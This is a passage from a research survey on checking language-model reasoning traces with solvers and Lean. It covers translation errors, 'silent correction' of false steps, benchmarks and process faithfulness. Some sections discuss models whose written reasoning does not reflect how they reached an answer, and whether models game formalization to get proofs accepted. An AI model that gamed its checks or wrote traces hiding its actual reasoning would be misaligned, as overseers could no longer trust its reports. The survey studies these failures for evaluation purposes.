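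Revision raises the share of traces that pass but hardly changes accuracy. After models had revised their failed traces, 60.1% passed on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. Overall accuracy went from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter, from 81.4% to 82.0% on BioASQ and from 80.0% to 81.4% on SARA. Training on the verdicts had a similar effect. When a small model was trained to prefer passing traces to failing ones, its share of verified traces on ProofWriter rose from 23.2% to 27.8%, while its accuracy rose only from 51.1% to 51.8%.

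Other systems use proof assistants instead of a solver. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) uses Isabelle to check explanations of why one sentence follows from another, and a model revises the explanations that fail. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) translates the steps of finished mathematical solutions into Lean. Feng and colleagues adapted an earlier system by Quan's group to their own questions, and it verified 14.8% of the traces on ProofWriter, 6.8% on SARA and 1.5% on BioASQ.

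### Dividing the work between programs and models

Three systems from 2026 divide the work in different ways. In all of them, a language model writes the translation.

| System | What a program checks | What a language model decides |
|---|---|---|
| LogicTrack | whether each conclusion follows from its premises | whether the premises are acceptable |
| VeryTrace | references between steps, calculations, constraints written as code | deductions, assumptions, constraints in English, the final conclusion |
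| FaithSieve | Lean proofs and refutations of selected claims, plain arithmetic | which steps look suspicious, whether each Lean statement matches its claim, the result when the formal evidence is not decisive |

#### LogicTrack

VeriCoT checks a trace after the model has finished it, whereas *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs its checks while the model is still reasoning. The prompt requires the model to list each step's premises, any linking explanation and the fact it derives. GPT-4o-mini translates these parts, and Z3 tests whether the derived fact follows. GPT-4o-mini also judges whether the premises come from the question and whether any added common sense is acceptable.

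The program combines the two results into a score. If the score is too low, the model receives the error and writes the step again. After two failed attempts, the program keeps the candidate with the highest score so that the trace can continue. A finished trace can therefore contain steps that failed the check.

Across eight sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B's share of failed steps fell from 42% to 19%, while its accuracy rose only from 55% to 57%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose more, from 71% to 78%. But on LogiQA, a set of questions that test logical reasoning about short passages, the same model's accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, even though its share of failed steps fell from 46% to 16%.

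Part of the measured improvement in the steps arises because Hu and colleagues use the same translator and solver to choose the steps and to grade them. Choosing steps that pass therefore raises the grade even if the reasoning is no better. A further experiment supports treating accuracy and the share of steps that pass as separate measures. After training on traces that contained mistakes and their corrections, Llama 3.1 8B reached 68% accuracy without a solver. On average, 43% of its steps failed the check, about as many as before the training.

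#### VeryTrace

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small language for reasoning traces. Each step is one of four types. A "compute" step contains an expression that a program can evaluate, such as x = 2 * 15, and the value the model gave for it. An "assume" step takes a premise from the problem, a "deduce" step applies a rule of inference, and a "conclude" step gives the answer.

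A program confirms that each step refers only to earlier ones, evaluates the expressions, and tests constraints such as "the robot never enters this square" after every step. A model judges the rest. How much the program can do depends on the subject:

| Problems | Calculations checked by the program | Constraints checked by the program |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 80.7% | 10.8% |
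| Robot planning, largest worlds | 71.2% | 35.6% |
| CLUTRR (family relationships in stories) | 2.8% | 0.8% |

On the stories, VeryTrace therefore consists almost entirely of model judgements in a formal layout. This layout may still help, because the judging model receives one inference at a time with its premises listed. With Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, accuracy on the stories rose from 36.0% without checking to 70.0% with VeryTrace. A method that uses only verification questions generated by the model did about as well, at 70.3%.

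The translation has two stages. The first model reads the problem but not the trace, and writes down the facts, assumptions and constraints. This prevents a translator from leaving out a constraint that the trace violates. The second model reads both and is also prompted to add any assumptions it finds in the trace. The separation therefore protects against omissions more than against unjustified additions.

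Zhong and colleagues also tested the checker alone on solutions to school mathematics problems. It accepted 9.7% of the solutions that contained an error and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. These problems consist largely of calculations, which suit the checker, so its error rates may be higher on other kinds of problems.

To estimate the quality of the translations, a language model rated 400 of them from 1 to 10. The average was 7.72 where VeryTrace's verdict was right and 7.55 where it was not. The small difference could mean that translation errors caused few of the wrong verdicts, or that the rating model missed many of those errors.

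#### FaithSieve

The third system locates the first error in a written mathematical proof. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways in which a correct Lean proof can mislead someone checking the text. One is that the Lean proof may cover more than the step being checked. For example, a proof might say "n is divisible by 4, so it is divisible by 8, so it is even". The first inference is wrong, but Lean will accept a proof of the overall claim that every number divisible by 4 is even. The system therefore breaks the text into small inferences and states separately what each one has to establish.

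Second, the Lean statement may not match the inference. Before a proof counts as evidence, a language model scores the statement from 0 to 1 on how well it preserves the premises (P), the conclusion (C) and the overall form (H). The total is

score = √(P × C) × H

H is the average of five marks, one of which is for the direction of the implication. A translation that reverses an implication and loses only that mark still gets 0.8 for H, and 0.8 in total if P and C get full marks. Wang and colleagues therefore also require direction, logical roles and the conclusion to pass separately. If a statement fails, the model revises it. If no version passes, the result is "inconclusive", even if Lean could prove the statement.

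The system was tested on 350 proofs of olympiad problems in which experts had marked the first error, if any. The table shows how many proofs each version judged correctly, either by finding the first error or by reporting that there was none.

| Version | With GPT-5.4 | With Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the proof and answers directly | 253 | 188 |
| Small inferences, reviewed in English without Lean | 257 | 249 |
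| Full system with the meaning check relaxed | 248 | 248 |
| Full system | 285 | 259 |

When the meaning check was relaxed, using formal evidence worked no better than reviewing the small inferences in English, and with GPT-5.4 it did slightly worse than answering directly. Lean helped only when the system filtered Lean's results by meaning. The effect is clear for GPT-5.4, but for the smaller model it amounts to 11 proofs out of 350. The filter is a language model, so it can miss the same conventions and omissions as any other model judge.

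### What "verified" means

A step is verified when its conclusion follows from the listed premises as translated. Feng and colleagues state that their system can prove that the formulas follow from one another, but cannot guarantee that the premises or the original English reasoning are correct.

The premises may be false. A language model judge accepted 84% of the common-sense premises that VeriCoT added on SARA, 91% on ProofWriter and 93% on BioASQ. A trace usually needs several premises, and one false premise is enough to undermine it. In the tax case, VeriCoT labelled as common sense the premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labour. This is a claim about the law, and the statute has exceptions for larger farm employers.

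The translation may also be wrong. The judge that screens VeriCoT's premises receives each premise in English with the source text, but it does not compare the English with the formula the solver uses. It can therefore approve an accurate quotation whose formula means something else. A translator can also turn an invalid step into a valid formula, which is known as silent correction.

Some steps have no good translation into first-order logic. One example is "Most people with this mutation respond to the drug, and Ana has the mutation, so she will probably respond." First-order logic cannot express "most" or "probably". A translator can declare the step untranslatable, or replace "most" with "all" and drop "probably". The second option makes the inference valid, but its premise is false and its conclusion is too strong.

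Causal claims raise a similar problem. A formula can record that there was a frost and that the crop died, but omit that the frost killed the crop. The formula then can't support the next step, that a greenhouse would have saved the crop. When a word is vague, the translator has to either leave the predicate undefined or invent a boundary for it. "Bob lives near his parents" might become "Bob lives within ten kilometres of his parents", and whether a later step passes may depend on that number.

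A valid step may still be irrelevant. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the question is whether Sally is bitter, but the trace begins by deriving that she is not opaque. A solver that tests only entailment accepts any number of such steps. No solver can show whether the model used the written steps to reach its answer.

### Ten translations in a row

A verdict on a whole trace depends on every translation in it. Suppose a model translates each step correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent. The probability that it translates all n steps correctly is then pⁿ. With p = 95% and n = 10, it would translate about 60% of traces without a mistake.

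| Correct translations per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Premises need translation as well. If each of ten steps brings in one new premise, there are twenty formulas. If each formula has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right falls to 36%.

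The 95% is an assumption for illustration. In Zhang and colleagues' study of textbook statements, an estimated 30% of the GPT-5.2 agent's translations that compiled were wrong, though newer models seem to do much better. A typical step in a trace is also simpler than a textbook theorem.

The other assumption, that mistakes in different steps are independent, affects the result considerably. Suppose each step has a 95% chance of being translated correctly. If no ten-step trace contained more than one mistake, half of the traces would contain one, because 10 × 5% = 50%. If mistakes always occurred together, 5% of traces would be wrong in every step and the other 95% would be entirely correct. The share of fully correct traces can therefore lie anywhere between 50% and 95%.

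A mistranslation can make a checker accept a wrong step or reject a correct one. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) call the first a *soundness error* and the second a *completeness error*. They study checkers that learn from examples, but the distinction applies to solvers too. They regard soundness errors as more serious in areas such as law and medicine, since later steps build on the accepted mistake. After a completeness error, the model can often try again.

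Retrying rejected steps can make a reasoning trace much more reliable. Suppose a model gets 80% of its steps right, and a checker accepts 10% of wrong steps and rejects 10% of correct ones. Of 100 attempts, the checker accepts 72 correct steps and 2 wrong ones. If the model retries each step until the checker accepts it, 72/74 = 97% of the accepted steps are correct. The share of ten-step traces with no wrong steps rises from 11% to 76%.

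This calculation is valid only if the checker's errors are independent from one attempt to the next. If the checker always accepts a particular mistake, each retry gives the model another chance to make that mistake.

### The same mistake in every step

When a trace reuses its vocabulary, mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the translator mistranslates a word the first time, the wrong symbol reappears in every later formula involving that word. The whole trace can still be consistent, because the solver does not use the meanings of predicate names. If some premises entail a conclusion, replacing a predicate throughout with another that takes the same number of arguments preserves the entailment.

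A shared mistake can also make invalid steps pass by giving two different claims the same formula. In a small example from the benefits trace, the English version of step 4 is that Charlie qualifies in 2023, but its formula, Qualifies(charlie), omits the year. The rule in step 3 uses the same predicate, so the missing year causes no mismatch between them.

Suppose the trace continues with "Charlie also qualifies in 2027", and the translator again leaves out the year. The formula is already in the accepted set, so the step passes. But Charlie will be 21 or 22 in 2027, which is too old under the rule. The correct step, "Charlie does not qualify in 2027", would become ¬Qualifies(charlie), which the solver would report as a contradiction. A two-place predicate, Qualifies(x, year), would prevent both errors.

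One of the biomedical traces in the VeriCoT study has a more serious problem of this kind. The question was whether connexin hemichannels, which are channels in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. According to the source text, they allow "the non-selective passage of molecules up to 1,000 Da", a measure of molecular weight. The translation was

∀m ∀c ((Hemichannel(c) ∧ CanEnter(m, c)) → weight(m) ≤ 1000)

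This formula means that nothing heavier than 1,000 Da can pass through. The sentence more naturally means that the channels let lighter molecules through without selecting among them. On that reading, the conditional should be reversed, so that a molecule can enter if it weighs at most 1,000 Da. The step passed the check because it had the same formula as its supporting premise.

The model's first trace ended with the claim that large therapeutic molecules can pass through these channels. Using a common-sense premise that these molecules weigh more than 1,000 Da, VeriCoT reported a contradiction. Feng and colleagues call this a subtle flaw in the reasoning. The contradiction disappears if the conditional is reversed, so the flaw may be in the translation.

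The revised trace passed, although it still contained the same formula. One of its claims was that a particular hemichannel, Cx43, lets both small molecules and macromolecules through. Under the formulas, any macromolecule would have to weigh more than 1,000 Da but also, because it can enter the channel, at most 1,000 Da. The formulas are therefore consistent only if no macromolecules exist, which the solver allows because no formula requires one to exist. The claim that macromolecules pass through Cx43 is then true only because there are none. The last step also needs a Cx43 channel to exist, but the printed premises do not establish this, so the published listing may be incomplete.

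A program could detect the empty category without using the English text. For each predicate, it could add a formula stating that the predicate applies to something, then use the solver to check whether the accepted set is still satisfiable. With the formula for "macromolecule" added, it would not be. The same test would miss the missing year in the benefits trace, because Charlie satisfies the predicate Qualifies. Someone would find that mistake only by comparing the formula with the sentence or trying an example from a different year.

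## When translation repairs the error

A solver can reject a wrong step only if the translation keeps the mistake. In *FaithformBench*, one translator was given the false step "2 × 54 = 118" and wrote a Lean theorem stating that 2 × 54 = 108. Lean accepts a proof of that theorem, so a program that checks reasoning this way would mark the false step as verified. Someone building a library of theorems might welcome the correction, because a library needs true statements, but checking an argument requires a translation that is false whenever the step is.

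### Four outcomes

A reasoning step claims that a conclusion follows from some premises. Its translation is a formal statement that if the premises hold, so does the conclusion. For example, the step from "a > b and b > c" to "a > c" is valid for real numbers, so a faithful translation of it is true. If the step concluded "c > a" instead, it would be invalid, and a faithful translation would be false. Comparing steps with their translations gives four cases:

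| | The formal statement is true | The formal statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The step is valid** | validity preserved | error induction |
| **The step is invalid** | silent correction | invalidity preserved |

*Error induction* makes a checker reject a correct step, and *silent correction* lets it accept a wrong one.

A translation that preserves validity or invalidity can still be wrong. *FaithformBench* describes an imaginary translator that writes 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one. Its output contains nothing from the step, but the benchmark does not detect this kind of semantic drift and would give the translator a perfect score because it never changes a verdict. Such a translator would also have to determine whether each step is valid before translating it, so the checker would only repeat the translator's verdict.

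### A test without reference translations

The benchmark starts from steps that people have already checked. ProcessBench, an earlier dataset, contains 3,400 solutions by language models to mathematics problems, from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad questions (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Experts labelled the errors in them. *FaithformBench* keeps 1,179 solutions that have none. GPT-5.2 split these into steps and recorded which earlier steps each one depends on. Removing the steps that only introduce notation, such as "Let x = 5", left 12,784 steps, most of them calculations.

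GPT-5.2 then wrote an altered version of each step, with instructions to change as little as possible and make the claim false but still plausible. On average, three language models judged that 97.8% of the alterations had succeeded. People checked 219 of them and agreed with GPT-5.2's verdict in 95.9% of cases. Excluding all alterations that the models judged unsuccessful changes no main result by more than 0.01.

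Eight translators turned both versions of each step into Lean, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried to prove each translation and its negation. The benchmark counts three kinds of failure:

| Rate | What it counts | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives (FNR) | original steps whose translation the prover refutes | error induction |
| False positives (FPR) | altered steps whose translation the prover proves | silent correction |
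| Translation failures (AFFR) | original and altered steps with no translation that compiles | no usable output |

Half of the inputs are original steps and half are altered ones, so the share of all inputs with a detected failure is

lower bound on unfaithfulness = ½ FNR + ½ FPR + AFFR

Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, the prover refutes 20 original steps and proves 300 altered ones, and 100 of the 2,000 translations fail to compile. As shares of the 2,000 translations, these failures give a lower bound of 1% + 15% + 5% = 21%. The true share of unfaithful translations may be higher, because the count leaves out semantic drift and because a weak prover can only lower the count, by missing failures.

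### What the eight translators did

Four of the translators are small models trained for the task: Goedel, Kimina, StepFun and Herald, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The other four are general models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen Plus.

Among the specialised models, Goedel was the best at preserving valid steps. It had the lowest rate of error induction overall, and on the three harder sets of problems it was the only one to produce usable output for more than 90% of inputs. On those sets it also had the highest rate of silent correction. On GSM8K, all four specialised models had high rates of silent correction.

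Goedel still had the lowest (best) combined bound of the four, followed by StepFun, with Kimina and Herald some distance behind. This ranking is of limited use for choosing a translator for a checker, because the bound weights failed compilations and silent corrections equally. A program can detect a failed compilation and set the step aside, but it has no such signal for a silent correction.

*FaithformBench* suggests that training explains the pattern. Developers train these models to produce correct Lean, so a model may learn to turn whatever it receives into something provable. The benchmark's calculation may also contribute, because each false-positive rate is a share of all altered steps, including those for which the translator produced nothing usable. A translator that often fails in this way has fewer opportunities to repair errors. Suppose translator A fails on 5% of altered steps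 and repairs 40% of the rest, while translator B fails on 50% and repairs 60% of the rest. A's false-positive rate is 38% and B's is 30%, although B repairs a larger share of the steps it translates. Goedel's high rate may therefore partly reflect how rarely it fails.

The general models made fewer silent corrections than the specialised ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also had lower combined bounds than Goedel on every set of problems. The prover proved original steps most often when Claude had translated them, and refuted altered steps most often when Gemini had.

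These models are much larger than the specialised ones, and their prompt included an instruction to formalise mathematical errors exactly as written. Two of the prompt's three worked examples contained false statements. The benchmark includes no results for the general models without this prompt. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of specialised training from the effects of size and instructions.

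The results for the specialised models do not depend much on how the errors were made. In a second version of the benchmark, a program altered the steps by fixed rules, such as changing the last number, swapping an operator or inserting "not". The ranking of the four models stayed the same. Goedel's results changed the most, with the share of altered steps that the prover could prove rising by 10.8 percentage points on MATH and OlympiadBench and by 8.8 on Omni-MATH.

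*FaithformBench* attributes this to the simpler errors, which a strong model can more easily spot and correct. But the rules sometimes produce a statement that is still true, such as when they turn "17 is odd" into "13 is odd". A faithful translation of that statement is also provable, so silent correction may not explain all of the increase.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* reports a more reassuring result about a related behaviour. It tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 first-order logic problems that required them to write both the axioms and the Lean proofs. Between 87% and 99% of the output compiled. When a model wrote the axioms and the proof together, the study found no evidence that it systematically exploited its freedom over the axioms to get a proof accepted. However, silent correction can happen without such a strategy, because a translator may simply write the number it expects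 to see.

### How invalid steps become provable

In *FaithformBench*'s examples, false steps became true statements in quite different ways:

| Altered step | Translator | Lean statement | Why it is provable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | StepFun | 2 × 54 = 108 | it has the right number |
| The length of the segment is 12 (it is 13) | GPT-5.2 | 12 = 12 | the segment is missing |
| 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)) | Qwen Plus | the same equation for natural numbers | Lean rounds both fractions down to 0 |
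| The change is the amount paid plus the total cost | Claude Opus 4.7 | if the change is that sum, then it is that sum | the claim is its own premise |
| 3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51 | Kimina | the same claim for a natural number x | no natural number satisfies the premise |

In Kimina's case, the original problem concerned a real number x with 3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. A program changed the 45 to 51, and Kimina declared x to be a natural number when it translated the altered step. Since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable. When Kimina translated the original step with 45, it correctly declared x to be real. One pair of translations is not enough to establish that the false number caused the change of type.

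Mohammad and Sheikh list type changes of this sort among four common kinds of mistranslation that survive type checking, along with reordered quantifiers, missing hypotheses and conclusions that are too general. In a pilot study of 400 translations, these four kinds accounted for 94% of the changes in meaning that people identified.

Of the translations in the table, only StepFun's corrects the mistake. The others lose or distort part of the content, and the result happens to be true. A search for contradictory hypotheses would find the problem in Kimina's theorem. A test for theorems that are too easy to prove would flag GPT-5.2's "12 = 12" and Claude's circular claim, but it would also flag many correct translations of school arithmetic.

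No test of the Lean code could find a defect in StepFun's theorem. Comparing the theorem with the sentence is easy in this case, because a program could list the numbers in both and detect that 118 is missing.

Translations without content also make the results on valid steps look better than they are. If GPT-5.2 had translated the original claim about the segment as "13 = 13", the benchmark would have counted the translation as preserving validity.

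Error induction often has a simpler cause: the translator leaves out a condition from the context. In one solution, a, b and c were the roots of x³ + 3x − 1, and the step being checked was that a³ + b³ + c³ = 3. Herald kept only the condition abc = 1. The prover refuted the theorem with the values 1, −1 and −1, which have a product of 1 but cubes that sum to −1. Anyone reading this counterexample can see that the values are not the roots, so the false alarm is fairly easy to resolve, whereas a silent correction produces no counterexample.

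### What a pass is worth

How far a passing step can be trusted depends on how many steps were wrong to begin with. Suppose that 20% of a model's steps are invalid, the translator silently corrects 30% of those, and 90% of valid steps pass. Suppose also that the checker rejects every invalid step that the translator does not correct. For 1,000 steps, the results are:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
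| 800 valid steps | 720 | 80 |
| 200 invalid steps | 60 | 140 |

Of the 780 steps that pass, 60 are invalid, or about 8%. Checking has reduced the share of invalid steps from 20% to 8%, which is useful but far from a guarantee. In general, if b is the share of steps that are invalid, s the share of those that the translator corrects, and v the share of valid steps that pass, then

share of passing steps that are invalid = bs / (bs + (1 − b)v)

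With the same translator, under 2% of the steps that pass are wrong if the model gets 5% of its steps wrong, but 25% are wrong if it gets half of them wrong. A pass is therefore weaker evidence that a step is correct when the model makes more errors.

Retrying the translation makes silent correction more likely. Many systems request a new translation when a proof fails, because the first translation may have been wrong. Suppose a system allows three independent attempts. The share of valid steps that pass rises from 90% to 99.9%, because each has three chances of a good translation. But the share of invalid steps that pass also rises, from 30% to 1 − 0.7³ = 66%. About 14% of the passing steps are then invalid, instead of 8%.

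The 30% is an illustration. A developer can estimate the figure for a particular translator by inserting known errors into correct steps, as *FaithformBench* does. The estimate may not hold for errors that models make on their own, because a translator can often work out an altered number from context but may be unable to supply a case that the argument overlooks.

### A correct proof of a wrong argument

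A translator has more freedom with a whole proof than with a single step. If a person has already stated the theorem in Lean, any valid proof of it will compile, whether or not it resembles the proof being translated.

Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with a true theorem and a wrong proof. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof has two errors. The first is the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The second is the claim that both factors are non-negative, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1.

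They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a correct proof of the theorem. Simplified to the line that matters, the difference is:

```
-- as written: Lean rejects this
have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1)^2 := by ring

-- repaired: Lean accepts this
have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
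```

The request was for code that followed the argument and compiled, and no complete proof could do both. One exchange can't show how often this happens, but it does show that code can compile even when the written proof it translates is wrong at its central step.

Translators can also replace a correct argument with a different one. In another exchange, the theorem was that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative for a real symmetric matrix A. The written proof changes to a basis in which A is diagonal. GPT-6 Astra's Lean proof skips this step and writes the trace as the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. Both proofs are correct, but Lean checked only the model's.

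Bastounis and colleagues trace both results to the usual procedure, in which a model uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. The model can succeed by following the proof where it is correct, but has to depart from it where it is wrong. The procedure therefore favours repairing the errors that a proofreader would want to find.

### How often translators follow an edited proof

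Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, measured how often this happens by making 2,637 small edits to mathematics problems and their written proofs. An edit changed a number, reversed a symbol such as + or ≤, or deleted the justification for a step. Seven models then translated each theorem and its proof. A language model labelled each output "faithful" if it contained the edit, "reverted" if it restored the original, and "unclear" otherwise. The percentages below are the share of outputs, excluding those labelled "unclear", that kept an edit made in the proof.

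| Model | Number, miniF2F | Number, MATH-500 | Symbol, miniF2F | Symbol, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofBridge | 39.4% | 41.4% | 44.9% | 41.4% |
| ProofFlow | 32.6% | 24.4% | 27.0% | 20.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 10.1% | 6.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 8.3% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 8.5% |
| Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B | 7.3% | 5.2% | 3.6% | 8.1% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3% | 2.9% | 8.3% | 3.1% |
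| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1% | 6.3% | 8.3% | 4.1% |

Of the seven models, only ProofBridge and ProofFlow were built for translating proofs, and even they restored the original more often than not. One edited proof contained the instruction to rewrite 4 as 5², which ProofBridge translated as 4 = 2². The other five models kept only 6.3% of these edits on average.

The models kept more of the edits that Gui and colleagues made to the theorem than of those made to the written proof. On miniF2F, ProofBridge kept about 80% of the theorem edits. This fits the explanation that the models mainly try to prove the theorem they are given and use the written proof as a hint.

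Gemini 3.1 Pro kept only about 23% of the edits to miniF2F theorems, although it was one of the best models at preserving errors in *FaithformBench*. The instructions may account for part of the difference, since Gui and colleagues asked for Lean code that compiles, whereas the *FaithformBench* prompt told the model to keep mistakes. The problems also differ, and Gui and colleagues suggest that Gemini recalls or works out the original problem. To find out whether a model preserves errors, a developer therefore has to test it with the prompt and the kind of text that the checker will use.

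The results for deleted justifications are harder to interpret. On miniF2F, between 57% and 86% of the outputs proved the claim whose justification had been deleted, and the study counts these as reverted. But people leave steps out of nearly every written proof, and a complete Lean proof has to supply them. Supplying a step misleads a reader only if the output does not mark it as missing from the text.

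### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The same issue has come up with a major research result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of a viscous fluid. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, or *blow up*, in finite time is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI has announced a proof that blow-up occurs. It published a paper and a repository of Lean code, which it describes as containing formalizations of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two and found that they differ.

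One difference between the paper and the Lean code is in a lemma about functions on a *torus*, here a square with opposite edges joined. Given a smooth function F with average value zero, the lemma finds the function φ whose rate of change in a certain fixed direction is F. The paper bounds φ and its derivatives up to order m using the derivatives of F up to order m + 4, but the closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

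The Lean proof needs one more derivative than the paper because it adds up the same series differently. Both proofs write F as a sum of waves, each with a pair of whole numbers k as its frequency. Solving for φ can multiply the size of each wave by roughly |k|. In the paper, four extra derivatives are enough to offset this and leave terms no larger than a constant times 1/(1 + |k|)³. The Lean proof uses a series whose terms shrink with the fourth power instead, which requires a fifth extra derivative.

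Lean checked an estimate that needs five extra derivatives, which is weaker than the paper's inequality, which needs four. The paper's inequality has therefore not been checked, but this is no reason to doubt it. The number of frequencies at distance about r from zero grows only in proportion to r, so the paper's series behaves like a sum of 1/r² and converges.

The other difference is in a bound on the effect of pressure, which the paper uses to prove that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference varies in space, and its proof avoids a theorem the paper cites. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at almost every moment.

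Bastounis and colleagues say they are assessing only the translation of OpenAI's written proof, not whether the proof is correct. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They compared the paper and the code by reading them side by side, and this comparison does not depend on their theorem about the limits of faithful translation. GPT-6 Astra reported the same discrepancies, though they had told it in their prompts that they suspected a mistranslation.

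How serious the mismatch is depends on what the Lean code is for. OpenAI promises formalizations of results, which need not include every inequality in the written proof. A different proof in Lean is as good as the written one for settling whether blow-up occurs. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with four derivatives has to check it in the paper, because the Lean code does not contain it.

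### Keeping the structure of Euclid's proofs

Lean cannot ensure that a formal proof follows a written argument, because its kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) therefore add requirements from outside Lean. Their system, PISTIS, translates proofs from Euclid's *Elements* sentence by sentence.

One of these proofs shows that if a triangle ABC has equal angles at B and C, then its sides AB and AC are equal. Euclid supposes instead that AB is longer. He marks off a length DB on AB equal to AC, and shows that triangle DBC would then equal triangle ACB, even though DBC is only part of ACB. A much shorter Lean proof lays the triangle on its mirror image, which proves the theorem without checking any of Euclid's argument.

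PISTIS works in two stages. A language model first divides the written proof into segments and writes a Lean statement for each, with "sorry" in place of its proof. The system then proves the statements in order, breaking a difficult one into smaller lemmas, and blocks any change to the statements themselves. The result has to meet five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | Who or what checks it |
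|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The segments, in order, make up the whole written proof | a script |
| Atomicity | Each segment makes a single assertion | a human expert |
| Atomic faithfulness | The Lean versions of the assertion and its assumptions are faithful | a human expert |
| Order | The formal assertions follow the order of the written ones | a script |
| Citation | Each proposition that a segment cites appears in the Lean proof before that segment's assertion | a script |

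Because the statements are fixed, the proof search cannot avoid a bad sentence. If PISTIS cannot prove a step, it tries to prove the step's negation or find a counterexample. In a language model's proof about isosceles triangles, one sentence claimed that the angle below the base, between the base and the extension of one of the equal sides, was a right angle. That angle is always obtuse, because the base angles of an isosceles triangle are always acute. PISTIS proved that the claim was false, whereas a translator free to change the argument could have dropped the sentence and proved the theorem another way.

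Mao and colleagues applied the system to 92 propositions from the first three books of the *Elements*, leaving out a few in Book III that their formal system cannot express. They marked 52 gaps, two of which were mistakes in the English edition. In one of these, the edition cites the proposition on halving an angle where the text halves a line. Fourteen reviewers compared a sample of the proofs with those of LeanEuclid, an earlier translation of Book I, without knowing which was which. They preferred the PISTIS version overall in 62% of 127 comparisons.

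The system still needs an expert to judge, for every proof, whether each Lean statement matches its sentence. This is the same problem as before, applied to shorter pieces of text. Euclid's proofs also suit the method unusually well because they are short, make one assertion at a time, and, in this edition, cite the propositions they use.

Mao and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary but not sufficient, and argue that complete faithfulness is impossible. A Lean proof that reproduced every gap in the text would be incomplete, so a complete proof must add something. For example, when Euclid writes "Let AB be greater", he does not explain why he can skip the case where AC is greater. PISTIS adds a proof that the two cases are symmetric, as a separate step that a reader can compare with the text.

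## Whether a checked trace shows how the model reasoned

A program can verify every step of a reasoning trace without establishing that the model used those steps to reach its answer. People confuse the two partly because researchers use "faithful" for three different claims: that a formula means the same as its sentence (semantic correctness), that each step follows from its premises (validity), and that the trace reflects the computation behind the answer (process faithfulness). In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) propose evaluating models for validity and process faithfulness separately.

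A trace can be valid and correctly translated without accurately recording how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model is asked whether Charlie qualifies for benefits, and the prompt mentions that an official thinks he does. The model might answer "yes" because of that remark and then write the four steps about Charlie's age and his parent. A solver would verify all four steps, but they would not explain the answer, because the model would have answered "yes" even if Charlie had been 40.

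An invalid trace can also accurately record how the model reasoned. Suppose a model asked to compute 2 × 54 + 10 writes that 2 × 54 = 118, adds 10 and answers 128. Lean can refute the first step, but if the model did get 118 and then add 10, the trace correctly shows where the wrong answer came from.

### Two models with the same trace

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes the difficulty with a chain of three expressions: a question e₁, an intermediate step e₂ and an answer e₃. Let f₁ be the function that correctly turns e₁ into e₂, and f₂ the one that turns e₂ into e₃. A model can produce its answer in two ways:

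- *stepwise*: the answer is f₂(e₂), whatever e₁ is
- *skip-step*: the answer is f₂(f₁(e₁)), whatever e₂ is

For example, let e₁ be 3 + 4 + 5 and e₂ be 7 + 5. Both models output 12. If someone changes e₂ to 8 + 5, the stepwise model outputs 13 and the skip-step model still outputs 12. Without that change, the two traces are identical, so a checker that receives only the trace must return the same result for both.

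*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) draws a related distinction. A trace is *sufficient* if it contains enough information to determine the answer, and *necessary* if the model relies on it instead of going straight from the prompt to the answer. Showing that the answer follows from the written steps is good evidence of sufficiency but no evidence of necessity.

### Types as a certificate

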